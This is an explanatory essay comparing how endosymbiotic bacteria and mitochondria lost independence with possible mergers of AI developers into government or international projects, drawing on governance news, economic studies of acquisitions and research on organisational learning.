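A cell can similarly mask a harmful mutation in its mitochondrial DNA. It has many copies of this DNA and often works normally until the share of faulty copies passes a threshold. In 1998 Carl Bergstrom and Jonathan Pritchard argued that bottlenecks in inheritance help expose these mutations to selection.

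Suppose a fifth of a mother's mitochondrial DNA is faulty. If each egg's DNA descends from a random sample of 10 copies, about 11 percent of eggs will receive no faulty copies (0.8¹⁰), and about 3 percent will receive at least five. Selection can then remove the most damaged eggs or embryos and leave some offspring with less damage than their mother. If each egg's DNA descends from 1,000 copies, nearly all eggs will have 16 to 24 percent faulty copies, and selection will have little variation to act on.

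Real bottlenecks in animals are usually wider than 10 copies. A mouse egg has about 200,000 copies, and the number per cell falls to hundreds or thousands during the first divisions after fertilisation. Random differences in how often each copy replicates then make the eggs differ more from one another. *Mitigating Mutational Meltdown in Mammalian Mitochondria* explains that this variation can delay the ratchet. But Buchnera also goes through a bottleneck, and aphids with badly damaged bacteria have fewer offspring. Bottlenecks alone therefore cannot explain why mitochondrial proteins have lasted so well.

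Cells can also destroy individual faulty mitochondria, a process called mitophagy. This allows selection inside one cell, as long as the cell can detect which ones are faulty. Researchers have shown selection against harmful variants in the egg-producing cells of mice, flies and humans. But some mitochondrial DNA copies itself faster than the rest while harming the animal, just as selfish bacteria can spread inside an insect.

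Recombination is a more direct defence where it occurs. Vertebrate mitochondrial DNA often mutates about 20 times as fast as nuclear DNA, but in plants, fungi, corals and sponges it may mutate more slowly than nuclear DNA. In plants, this is because recombination repairs the mitochondrial DNA, although it also rearranges the genome. The mitochondria of some corals have gained a repair gene, msh1, probably from a virus.

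Nuclear genes can compensate for damage that remains. They encode the enzymes that attach amino acids to mitochondrial transfer RNAs. *Relaxed sequence constraints favor mutational freedom in idiosyncratic metazoan mitochondrial tRNAs* argues that these enzymes have evolved to recognise a transfer RNA mostly by its shape and to help it fold. Many changes to the RNA's sequence then do no harm, and a later mutation can make up for an earlier one.

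Compensation makes the nucleus depend on one version of the mitochondria. In some natural hybrids, nuclear and mitochondrial genes do not match, and one such mismatch is lethal. Bennett and Moran predicted the same kind of problem for crosses between insect populations.

### A more recent organelle

The marine alga Braarudosphaera bigelowii contains a bacterium, UCYN-A, at an earlier stage of the same process. UCYN-A turns nitrogen gas into a form that living things can use. Jonathan Zehr first found a piece of its DNA in Pacific seawater in 1998. Its lineage has lived with the algae for about 91 million years and has lost the photosynthesis genes that its relatives have.

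Coale, Loconte and colleagues (2024), in *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga*, concluded that UCYN-A had become an organelle, which they named the nitroplast. X-ray images showed that it divides in step with the alga's other organelles. The team compared the proteins in isolated UCYN-A with those in the whole alga and found more than 350 proteins encoded by the alga's genes concentrated in UCYN-A. Many fill gaps in UCYN-A's pathways. About 62 percent have a similar extra piece at the end, which probably directs them to UCYN-A. About half of the proteins UCYN-A needs come from the alga, according to the Advanced Light Source, the research facility that provided the X-rays.

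The table compares it with other bacteria and organelles at different stages, mostly using figures from Sørensen and colleagues.

| Endosymbiont or organelle | Age of the partnership in millions of years | Genome in kilobases | Host proteins found in it | Its genes working in the host nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchnera, in pea aphids | about 150 | 640 | One confirmed | None |
| Spheroid bodies, in certain diatoms | 12 to 35 | 2,500 to 3,000 | Six, perhaps only on the surface | None found |
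| Nitroplast | about 91 | 1,400 | More than 350 | None found |
| Chromatophore, a photosynthetic organelle in an amoeba | 90 to 140 | about 1,000 | Hundreds | About 60 |
| Human mitochondrion | at least 1,800 | 16.6 | More than 1,000 | Hundreds |

Buchnera is older than the nitroplast (UCYN-A) but imports far fewer proteins, so age does not determine how far integration goes. Large-scale import also does not require gene transfer. The alga apparently supplies UCYN-A with proteins from genes that did not come from UCYN-A, so other host genes can fill much of the role that transferred genes filled in mitochondria.

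Johnston (2024), in *The Nitroplast and Its Relatives Support a Universal Model*, tested whether the genes that remain in UCYN-A and six other endosymbionts follow the same rules as those in mitochondria. He compared each endosymbiont's proteins with those of a relative, usually free-living, on two chemical properties, including hydrophobicity. The differences were in the predicted direction in 13 of 14 comparisons, but they were smaller than in mitochondria and could partly reflect changes in the remaining genes rather than which genes remained.

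UCYN-A also depends on the alga more than the alga depends on it. UCYN-A needs the alga's proteins to function, and nobody has grown it by itself. The alga can lose UCYN-A in the laboratory if the water contains other nitrogen compounds, so it seems to need only what UCYN-A produces.

### The success of the whole

Mitochondria cannot live outside a cell, but their loss of independence did not prevent eukaryotes, which include every animal and plant, from spreading across the planet. Johnston and Williams cite a hypothesis that the loss of mitochondrial genes even helped make complex life possible, because having many small mitochondria, each with only a few genes, gave the cell much more energy for every gene it maintained.

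The success of eukaryotes is weak evidence that such mergers usually turn out well, because all mitochondria descend from one merger and similar partnerships that failed may have left no trace. Animal mitochondria also stayed useful partly because the host took over most of their genes, repaired and recombined them, and kept sending the proteins made from them back to the mitochondria.

The host can still lose its mitochondria if its way of life changes. Some single-celled parasites that live without oxygen have only remnants of mitochondria, with no DNA, and Veeraragavan and colleagues mention one eukaryote living without oxygen that appears to have lost even those.

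## In what ways are AI developers being joined to governments or to each other?

As of December 2026, no leading AI developers have merged with each other. Companies and governments have proposed or created looser ties, which leave each developer mostly independent.

In an integrated project, formerly separate AI developers share control, staff, computing power or models under one authority. A developer has standalone capacity if it can train, test, repair and run its systems without the larger body it belongs to. The table orders the possible ties roughly by how much standalone capacity a developer gives up.

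| Step | What a developer shares | What it keeps | How far it had gone by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Rules and test methods | Ownership, staff, computers and models | Three US companies plan a standards body |
| Government oversight | Information and access for testing, and sometimes the final say over a release | Ownership, staff and computers | Binding law in the EU, a coordinating task force in the US |
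| State shareholding | Part of its profits, and sometimes votes or a board seat | Its technical work and usually its daily management | Stakes in some Chinese developers, remarks by the US president |
| Pooled computing power | Some or all of the machines it trains on | Its staff and models | Seven European countries have launched a joint laboratory |
| Full merger | Staff, computers, models and control | Little or nothing of its own | Proposals only |

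No official scale of this kind exists, and the steps can overlap. A government could own a tenth of a company without interfering in how it is run, or decide which models the company may release without owning any of it.

### Common standards

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), it would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US self-regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's planned name and reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight.

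The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies now intend to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

FINRA is a private organisation, but US law requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business, whereas an AI developer that left a purely voluntary body could go on training and selling models.

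Some large developers may never join. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, advised President Trump against the idea.

Companies that join a standards body give up very little. Each would still have its own researchers, computers and models, and could leave with all of them.

### Government oversight

In early October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which he said would keep America leading the world in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). The name follows an executive order requiring the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

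The Super Intelligence Force is a federal task force for coordinating the administration's approach to AI, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* adds that it will combine federal work on AI with industry engagement. Neither task requires a company to hand over staff, computers or models.

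Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads the Super Intelligence Force. WBHP's *Trump Launches Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Trump created the Force after a White House meeting at which AI executives agreed to regulate themselves. The administration therefore seems to be letting the companies set many of the standards, at least for now.

The Force could become more than a coordinator. RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026) links to a December opinion piece in which Frances Townsend, a former White House homeland security adviser, argued that the Force had a chance to strengthen national security. A security role could bring closer ties with developers but would not by itself make them part of the government.

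The European Union's AI Act gives a government more power over developers. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine those that do not comply. The companies still own their models and do the technical work themselves.

### State shareholding

In June 2026 President Trump spoke about the government taking part-ownership of AI companies. His administration had already bought into Intel, a chipmaker that AI depends on. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10 percent for $8.9 billion. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

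A small stake can give a government influence over an AI developer. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed firm bought 1 percent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and received a board seat. Funds backed by Chinese cities have invested in Zhipu, another AI developer.

A developer's independence depends on which rights its shareholders have. A passive shareholder doesn't affect a developer's ability to operate alone, but one that can appoint managers or block decisions could move the company towards a merger, for example by making it share its models with a rival.

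Companies also own parts of each other. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it. Google has invested in Anthropic, although the two compete.

### Pooled computing power

Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, so computing power is an obvious thing to share. The EU is offering €10 billion towards seven "AI gigafactories" and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, making it about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU. Together they would more than double the capacity of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres.

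European officials present this as a way to reduce dependence. In a report that McNeil cites, the Commission warns that relying on foreign cloud companies, which rent out computing power, puts data and the continuity of services at risk. The five largest cloud providers in the EU are all American. A European developer that moved to a shared European facility would still depend on someone else's machines, but European governments would have more say over them.

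Private companies are making similar arrangements. The French developer Mistral and ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, plan to build European computing capacity together, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. In the United States, Anthropic buys computing power from Google.

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) goes further by giving shared computing power to a shared laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The official announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes it as a public-private initiative that pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory.

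Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the EFAI laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and says work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027. The two figures are compatible if the larger includes public contributions.

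Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) says that the EFAI laboratory will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, and will have 100 million chip-hours of computing a year. AI agents wrote that article and no human checked it before publication, so the figure needs confirmation. If it is right, EFAI will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running all year (100 million chip-hours divided by 8,760 hours), roughly a ninth of the minimum planned for one gigafactory.

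EFAI appears to be the result of an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission. *Frontier AI Initiative*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, describes that plan as a non-profit initiative to start in the first quarter of 2026. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that its funding, location and leadership were still undecided. The initiative was meant to do research too early for commercial use and to help new companies grow out of the laboratory.

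EFAI is a new organisation, and its founders have not announced that it will absorb any existing developer. Mistral, for instance, keeps its own models and staff. The new laboratory will rely on its members' computers from the start, so it may never have much capacity of its own to lose.

### Full merger

In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described three possible routes for AI development. One was a body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that would in effect merge the leading AI laboratories. No such merger has taken place. The closest precedent is from 2023, when Google merged its two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, both of which it already owned.

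CERN is an odd model for a merger. Its member states pay for particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone, but most of the physicists who use them work for universities and research institutes that keep their own staff and choose much of their own research. An AI laboratory organised in the same way would pool computing power. Altman's version would go further by merging the leading laboratories.

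The European proposals for a "CERN for AI" also differ from his. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* recommends a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that the EU uses to run research programmes with member countries and companies. CFG thinks this would make the project accountable to the public while letting it act like a technology startup. Membership tiers would let more countries join later without giving all of them access to sensitive technology.

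CFG estimates that the project it has in mind would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years, about thirty times EFAI's reported initial funding.

Leaving would be harder after a merger than at any earlier step. A company can quit a standards body quickly, and one that rents shared computers can take its models and staff elsewhere if it finds other machines. A former member of a merged project would have to recover or rebuild its research team, computing power and models.

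### The case for a single project

Most arguments for a single project start from competition between developers. A developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to shorten its safety tests, and its rivals then have a reason to do the same. If all the leading Western developers belonged to one project, none of them could gain by rushing ahead of the others. The project could also combine their chips, which might give it a longer lead over China and more time for safety work.

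Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for government control in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to become decisive for military power, and argues that only the government can adequately protect companies' most valuable models from foreign spies. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, so a spy who copies the file has the model.

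Aschenbrenner also objects to leaving such power with company executives. A chief executive answers mainly to a board, whereas a government has courts, elections and a military chain of command. He does not think the state has to buy the companies outright. He suggests that a joint venture of AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government could serve the same purpose, much as private contractors build weapons for the US military. In practice, the venture would still be an integrated project under government authority.

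### The case against

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, examined these claims in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that a single project would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power.

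Merging Western AI developers into one US government project would have an unclear effect on racing. It would end the race among those developers, but China might see the large project as a threat and speed up its own work. The merged project could have a longer lead over China because it had more chips, or a shorter one because it no longer faced competition at home.

Merging could also make security better or worse. A single project would have fewer places to defend and probably more government help, but it would be a more attractive target for spies. The government could help several companies protect their models without merging them.

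Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that a single project would concentrate power. When several developers have similar models, each limits what the others can do, and customers can go elsewhere. The people in charge of a single project would have no domestic rival with comparable AI, so it would be easier for a small group to use the technology to gain control over everyone else.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes government control more firmly. In a 2023 study of global AI governance, he argued that strict central control would require extensive surveillance and could itself become a grave danger, and that rival states would probably ignore the rules. He prefers a mix of industry standards, existing law and cooperation among many organisations.

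Aschenbrenner and his critics all fear unchecked power but disagree about who is more likely to abuse it. The answer depends largely on whether courts and legislatures could still restrain a government that alone controlled the most capable AI. Aschenbrenner's comparison with ordinary military contracting gives limited reassurance, because buying weapons from several companies does not give a government a monopoly on a technology the whole economy uses.

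A single project could also belong to several countries. Later work from Forethought tentatively favours an international project if it is well designed. One of its models is Intelsat, which the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. Members invested in the system, and their votes reflected their shares. This gave the United States the most influence at first, but other countries still had reason to join.

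Like a national project, an international one could hold a monopoly and attract spies. But no single government would control it completely, and a project that included China could reduce the race that worried Hadshar and Davidson. Intelsat's members shared satellites, though, and could keep their own telephone companies. Persuading AI developers to give up their models and research teams would be much harder.

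## Do human organisations lose abilities when they are absorbed?

There is no merger of leading AI developers to study, so the evidence has to come from other research companies. Economists have used patents to follow thousands of takeovers. Their studies mostly measure whether research got worse afterwards (degeneration) and rarely show whether a company became dependent.

### Research after a takeover

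Comparing a company before and after its takeover can mislead, because owners may sell when research is already declining or just after a big idea has paid off. To address this problem, Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, compared companies that went through a friendly merger with companies whose friendly merger failed for reasons unrelated to their research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. If chance decided which deals went ahead, the two groups' research should have developed in the same way without the mergers.

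Seru measured the novelty of a company's research by how often later patents cited its patents. The effect of a merger is then

(M₁ − M₀) − (F₁ − F₀)

M₀ and M₁ are the average citations per patent before and after the deal for companies that merged, and F₀ and F₁ are the same averages for companies whose deals failed. Subtracting the change for the companies whose deals failed removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general decline in citations.

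Novelty fell by about 60 percent compared with the failed deals. The fall came from diversifying mergers, in which a company joins a conglomerate with other lines of business. Seru found no such change in other mergers. Inventors left at similar rates whether or not the deal went through, but the impact of the average inventor's work fell by more than half after a merger.

Seru argues that the fall occurred because managers at headquarters find it hard to judge new research. Researchers who compete with other divisions for money may exaggerate their results, and managers who expect this avoid unusual projects. The fall was larger when the buyer already moved a lot of money between its divisions. *Firm Boundaries Matter* also reports that conglomerates with more novel research tend to have decentralised research budgets.

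Some of the novel research may have moved elsewhere. Buyers formed more alliances and joint ventures after these mergers, and about 40 percent of the fall occurred where they did. Koh, Wang and You (2020) made the same comparison with failed deals and found that acquired companies became less innovative too. But they also found that research productivity rose after mergers, so part of the lost output may reflect smaller budgets rather than lost ability.

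Bena and Li (2013), in *Corporate Innovations and Mergers and Acquisitions*, compared completed deals with withdrawn bids between 1984 and 2006 and found that merging significantly improved the companies' combined innovation if their technologies had overlapped beforehand. AI developers build very similar systems, so on this evidence a merger between them has better prospects than the diversifying mergers in Seru's study.

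However, a failed bid may itself harm the bidder. *Technological Innovation and Acquisitions* found that in the three years after a bid, failed bidders fell behind similar companies that had made no bid, while successful bidders kept up with theirs. If the failure caused this, some of the gain that Bena and Li measured could come from the comparison group getting worse.

### What happens to the researchers

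Other economists have followed individual people. Verginer, Parisi and colleagues compared inventors at acquired companies with inventors at companies acquired later (*The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity*, 2022). Ornaghi and Cassi studied the drug industry (*Acquisitions, inventors’ turnover, and innovation*, 2026). He and Xue used US census records to study mergers in many industries (*Monopolizing Minds*, 2025). Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe traced the staff of startups that eight large technology companies had bought (*Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, 2025).

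| Study | Deals | Departures from acquired companies | Research afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verginer and colleagues | 1,375 in biotechnology, 1990 to 2010 | Up 13.5 percentage points over five years | Patents, weighted by citations, down 35 percent |
| Ornaghi and Cassi | 513 in pharmaceuticals, 1988 to 2015 | Moves to other employers up 12 to 19 percentage points | Nearly one patent fewer per inventor who stayed, about two fewer per inventor who moved |
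| He and Xue | About 3,300 in the United States, 2005 to 2017 | Down 5 percent for inventors with few other possible employers, up 5 percent for the rest | 20 percent fewer patents from inventors with few other possible employers than from the rest |
| Ederer and colleagues | About 1,200 by technology companies | 55 percent of staff gone after three years | Acquired patents cited more often |

Ornaghi and Cassi also found that inventors became 8 to 18 percentage points more likely to stop patenting after a takeover, and that a takeover made even the most productive inventors more likely to stop. Some may have retired or taken jobs that do not lead to patents. Some buyers also closed whole sites. Glaxo, for example, bought Wellcome in the 1990s and closed its main British research centre, which had 1,500 scientists and other staff.

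People often leave technology companies, so some of these departures would have happened anyway. The management researcher J. Daniel Kim told Knowledge at Wharton that workers from acquired US startups were twice as likely to leave as the same buyers' regular hires with nearly identical profiles. The difference was larger for the best employees, even though buyers usually offer stock options that reward people for staying three or four years.

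These results seem to conflict with Seru's finding that inventors left at similar rates in completed and failed mergers. One possible reason is that a failed bid also unsettles a company's staff. Verginer and colleagues, and Ornaghi and Cassi, used comparison groups that had not just been through a bid.

Knowledge that an acquired company loses may be useful elsewhere. Ederer and colleagues found that other companies, as well as the buyer, cited the acquired patents more after the deal. The increase was smaller when the buyer kept more of the staff, which suggests that people who left spread what they knew. The overall effect on invention may still be negative, however. In *Acquisitions and their effect on start‑up innovation*, a study of 60 countries for the OECD, Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2025) found that startups patented less after a takeover and that their buyers did not make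 up the difference.

Inventors do better after an acquisition when they work closely with the buyer's researchers. In Ornaghi and Cassi's data, inventors who did this lost very little output. Verginer and colleagues found that inventors became more productive if their expertise overlapped strongly with the buyer's.

*Inter-Firm Inventor Collaboration and Path-Breaking Innovation* (Li and Wang, 2023) studied 942 US deals and counted radical patents, which combine areas of knowledge that earlier patents had not combined. Inventors in teams drawn from both companies produced about 0.39 radical patents over five years, compared with 0.14 for inventors in unmixed teams. Some of this gap probably arose because the buyer's inventors tended to choose productive, well-connected partners.

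He and Xue point to a problem that good teamwork may not remove. An inventor with few other possible employers has less power to bargain for a share of the profit from an idea, and so less reason to put effort into developing one. Inventors whose options shrank most, including inventors at the buying company, earned less and produced fewer patents. Mergers between companies with complementary research raised output, but across all the mergers the losses were larger.

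A merger of leading AI developers would be an extreme case, because only a few employers can train the most capable models. It might also not produce the gains that He and Xue expect when two companies' research is complementary, because the leading developers' research may be too similar.

There is less evidence on whether acquired companies could become independent again. *Post Merger Restructuring of the Labor Force* (2026) examined 1,043 German acquisitions and found that the acquired companies lost, on average, more than half their workforce by the end of the second year after the takeover. The decline was concentrated in companies that closed completely, which have no capacity left to operate alone. Some parts of companies do separate again, as spinoffs. He and Xue found signs that spinoffs raised the productivity of inventors who had few other possible employers, but they had too few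 cases to be sure.

### How close connection reduces variety

After a merger, people may also try fewer different ideas. The organisation theorist James March described a trade-off between exploration, or trying new things, and exploitation, or getting better at what already works. His *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) used a simulation to show how an organisation can stop exploring too early.

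In the simulation, reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs about these facts, each 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. The organisation has its own set of beliefs, called the code, which starts at 0 for every fact. In each period, if the code contains a belief that differs from a person's, that person adopts it with probability p₁.

The code also learns from people, but only from those who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, the chance that the code stays the same is

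(1 − p₂)ᵏ

p₂ is how readily the code learns, and k is the number of these better-informed people who disagree with it minus the number who do not. If p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, the code has a 12.5 percent chance of staying the same.

Nobody in the simulation observes reality directly, so the code can improve only while some people disagree with it. Over time, everyone comes to share the beliefs in the code and learning stops, even if some of those beliefs are wrong. March ran each version 80 times and found that organisations ended up with more knowledge when people adopted the code slowly. The results were best by far when the code was also updated quickly from people's beliefs.

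A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a group in which everyone learned at the mixture's average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners gained most of the benefit before the group reached agreement. An individual therefore has little reason to learn slowly, even though the organisation needs some people who do.

*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulates people, called agents, who copy each other directly. A hundred agents work on a problem with 20 yes-or-no choices, which can be combined in about a million ways. The value of each choice depends on five others, so many combinations cannot be improved by changing a single choice, even though better combinations exist. In each round, an agent copies a neighbour's solution if it is better than its own. Otherwise the agent changes one choice at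 random and keeps the change if it helps.

When every agent could see all the others, good solutions spread quickly and the group improved fastest. But soon all the agents had the same solution and stopped improving. When they stood in a line and could see only the agents next to them, solutions spread slowly, so several different ones lasted long enough to improve, and the group ended up with a better result. On a simple problem, where each choice has a fixed value, letting every agent see all the others did no lasting harm because small improvements always lead to the best solution.

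Isolation keeps Buchnera's variety low, whereas these simulated groups lose variety because their members share too much. More contact would probably help Buchnera, but it could make these groups worse.

People in experiments do not always behave like the agents. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a map for oil over 15 rounds. They designed the map to favour poorly connected groups, but well-connected groups did better. The connections affected how much people chose to explore, which the simulation had not allowed for. Brackbill found the opposite in *The Network Structure of Collective Innovation*, where less efficient networks did better on complex problems.

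In 2018 Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer tested the effect of varying how much contact group members had over time. They asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Groups whose members never saw each other's answers found the best routes more often than groups in constant contact, but their average answer was worse. Groups whose members shared answers only now and then got most of both benefits.

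New staff can also restore variety. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* extends March's simulation and finds that a little staff turnover offsets the harm from adopting the organisation's code too quickly. Departures after a merger would help in this way only if the organisation hired new people with different ideas.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

In March's model, the code can learn anything that a member believes. *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006) also includes tacit knowledge, which people can learn from each other but an organisation cannot put into its rules and documents. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

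MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. In The Independent, they describe how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos during the Second World War, because he thought designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

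Later weapons programmes took years even with detailed information. The Soviet Union had a description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but did not test its own until 1949. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took nearly six years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in January 1947. A lack of tacit knowledge slowed both countries, but so did the need to build factories and reactors to produce the nuclear material.

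MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers had no successors, much of the ability to design them could disappear, and later engineers would have to reinvent it. For advocates of disarmament, this could be an advantage. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

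The United States lost some of this know-how by accident. Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine missiles. Production ended around 1989. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records of how to make Fogbank and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left.

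The agency built a new plant and was making usable Fogbank again by 2008. According to the auditors, the problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the programme's cost and delayed it by at least a year. The agency finished refurbishing the warheads in December 2018.

Los Alamos explained in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009 that recreating the old process had not been enough because one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew would have left out the reason their process worked.

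The United States lost this ability because it stopped using it and the people who had it left, not because of a merger. A bacterium similarly loses a gene that selection no longer preserves. Unlike Buchnera, the country could recover what it had lost, because it still had skilled chemists, old material to study and a strong reason to pay for the work.

### AI laboratories inside larger companies

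DeepMind, the best-known AI laboratory to join a larger company, became more capable after Google bought it in 2014. In 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its AlphaFold system, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Jumper joined after the takeover, in 2017.

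DeepMind kept its name and leadership after Google bought it, and Google did not merge it with Brain for nine years. But it relied heavily on its owner's money. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, cancelled £1.1 billion of its debt. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had sought more independence for years and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind may therefore have become more dependent as its research improved. It is impossible to know whether it would have achieved more or less on its own.

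DeepMind's record may also be unusual. In a June 2025 draft of their study, Ederer and colleagues report that only 42 percent of the staff of startups that Google bought were still there three years later.

Some AI companies lost the ability to build leading models after a larger company hired their researchers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including two of its three founders. Inflection stayed in business, but later that year its new chief executive said it was no longer trying to build the most advanced models.

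Google made a similar deal with Character.AI in August 2024, hiring its two founders and some of its researchers. The Financial Times reported two months later that Character.AI had stopped training its own large language models. Its interim chief executive said competing to build them had become too expensive, so the company might have stopped even if those researchers had stayed.

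## Does the comparison hold for a merged AI developer, and what would follow?

An endosymbiont depends on its host for supplies and has few ways to correct its own damage. Both could be true of an AI developer inside an integrated project. But companies do not accumulate random mutations, and people can rebuild an ability once they notice it is missing.

### What researchers have argued about AI and evolution

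The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that humans and AI could one day become a single evolutionary individual, a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. Their main example, according to the Santa Fe Institute, is the origin of complex cells. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes one possible future in which humans would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. In the same piece, Hochberg says that many evolutionary transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of life.

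Rainey (2026) is less reassuring in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. He points out that one of the two partners in the first complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. He argues that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they made AI. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what else a combination of humans and AI would need to count as a single mind.

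These papers are about people and AI systems, so they provide no evidence about AI developers that merge with each other. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) make a more directly applicable argument in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. They observe that the parts of a larger whole repeatedly become simpler and less able to live alone. They attribute this to the need for control, since simple parts are easier to manage, even though capable ones are more useful. Ants and other social insects, for example, have specialised castes with smaller brains.

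If this is right, a developer could lose its independence without decay. The managers of an integrated project might prefer divisions that each do one job and cannot act alone. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think such simplification probably limits how much novelty the whole can produce. But they treat human culture as an exception, because people move freely between overlapping groups. Staff who could not easily leave a secret project would lose some of that freedom.

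### The conditions compared

The table compares Buchnera with AI developers after a full merger. None of the biologists or economists discussed so far makes this comparison, and the ratings in the last column are inferences from their findings.

| Condition | In Buchnera | In a merged AI developer | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply by the host | The aphid provides sugar and simple amino acids | The project provides money and computing power | Yes |
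| Weaker selection | Chance outweighs small differences in reproduction | No domestic rival can take its customers | Partly |
| Few independent lineages | An effective size of 10 to 20 between aphid generations | One organisation where there were several | Partly |
| No exchange with outsiders | No sign of new genes in over 100 million years | Security rules restrict hiring and publishing | Partly, depending on secrecy |
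| Lost repair | Parts of several DNA repair systems are missing | Testers share managers and methods with the people they check | Yes, if testing merges too |
| Lock-in on both sides | Neither partner can reproduce normally alone | The developer cannot easily leave, and the government has no other supplier | Partly |
| Random damage that cannot be undone | Muller's ratchet | People can trace mistakes and restore earlier versions | No |

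The comparison holds best where the host supplies what the bacterium needs. A developer that gets its chips from the project has little reason to keep the staff who buy chips, arrange electricity and run data centres, just as Buchnera had no use for genes that made what the aphid already supplied. DeepMind came to rely on Google's money while its research was improving, so a developer can become dependent in this way without its work getting worse.

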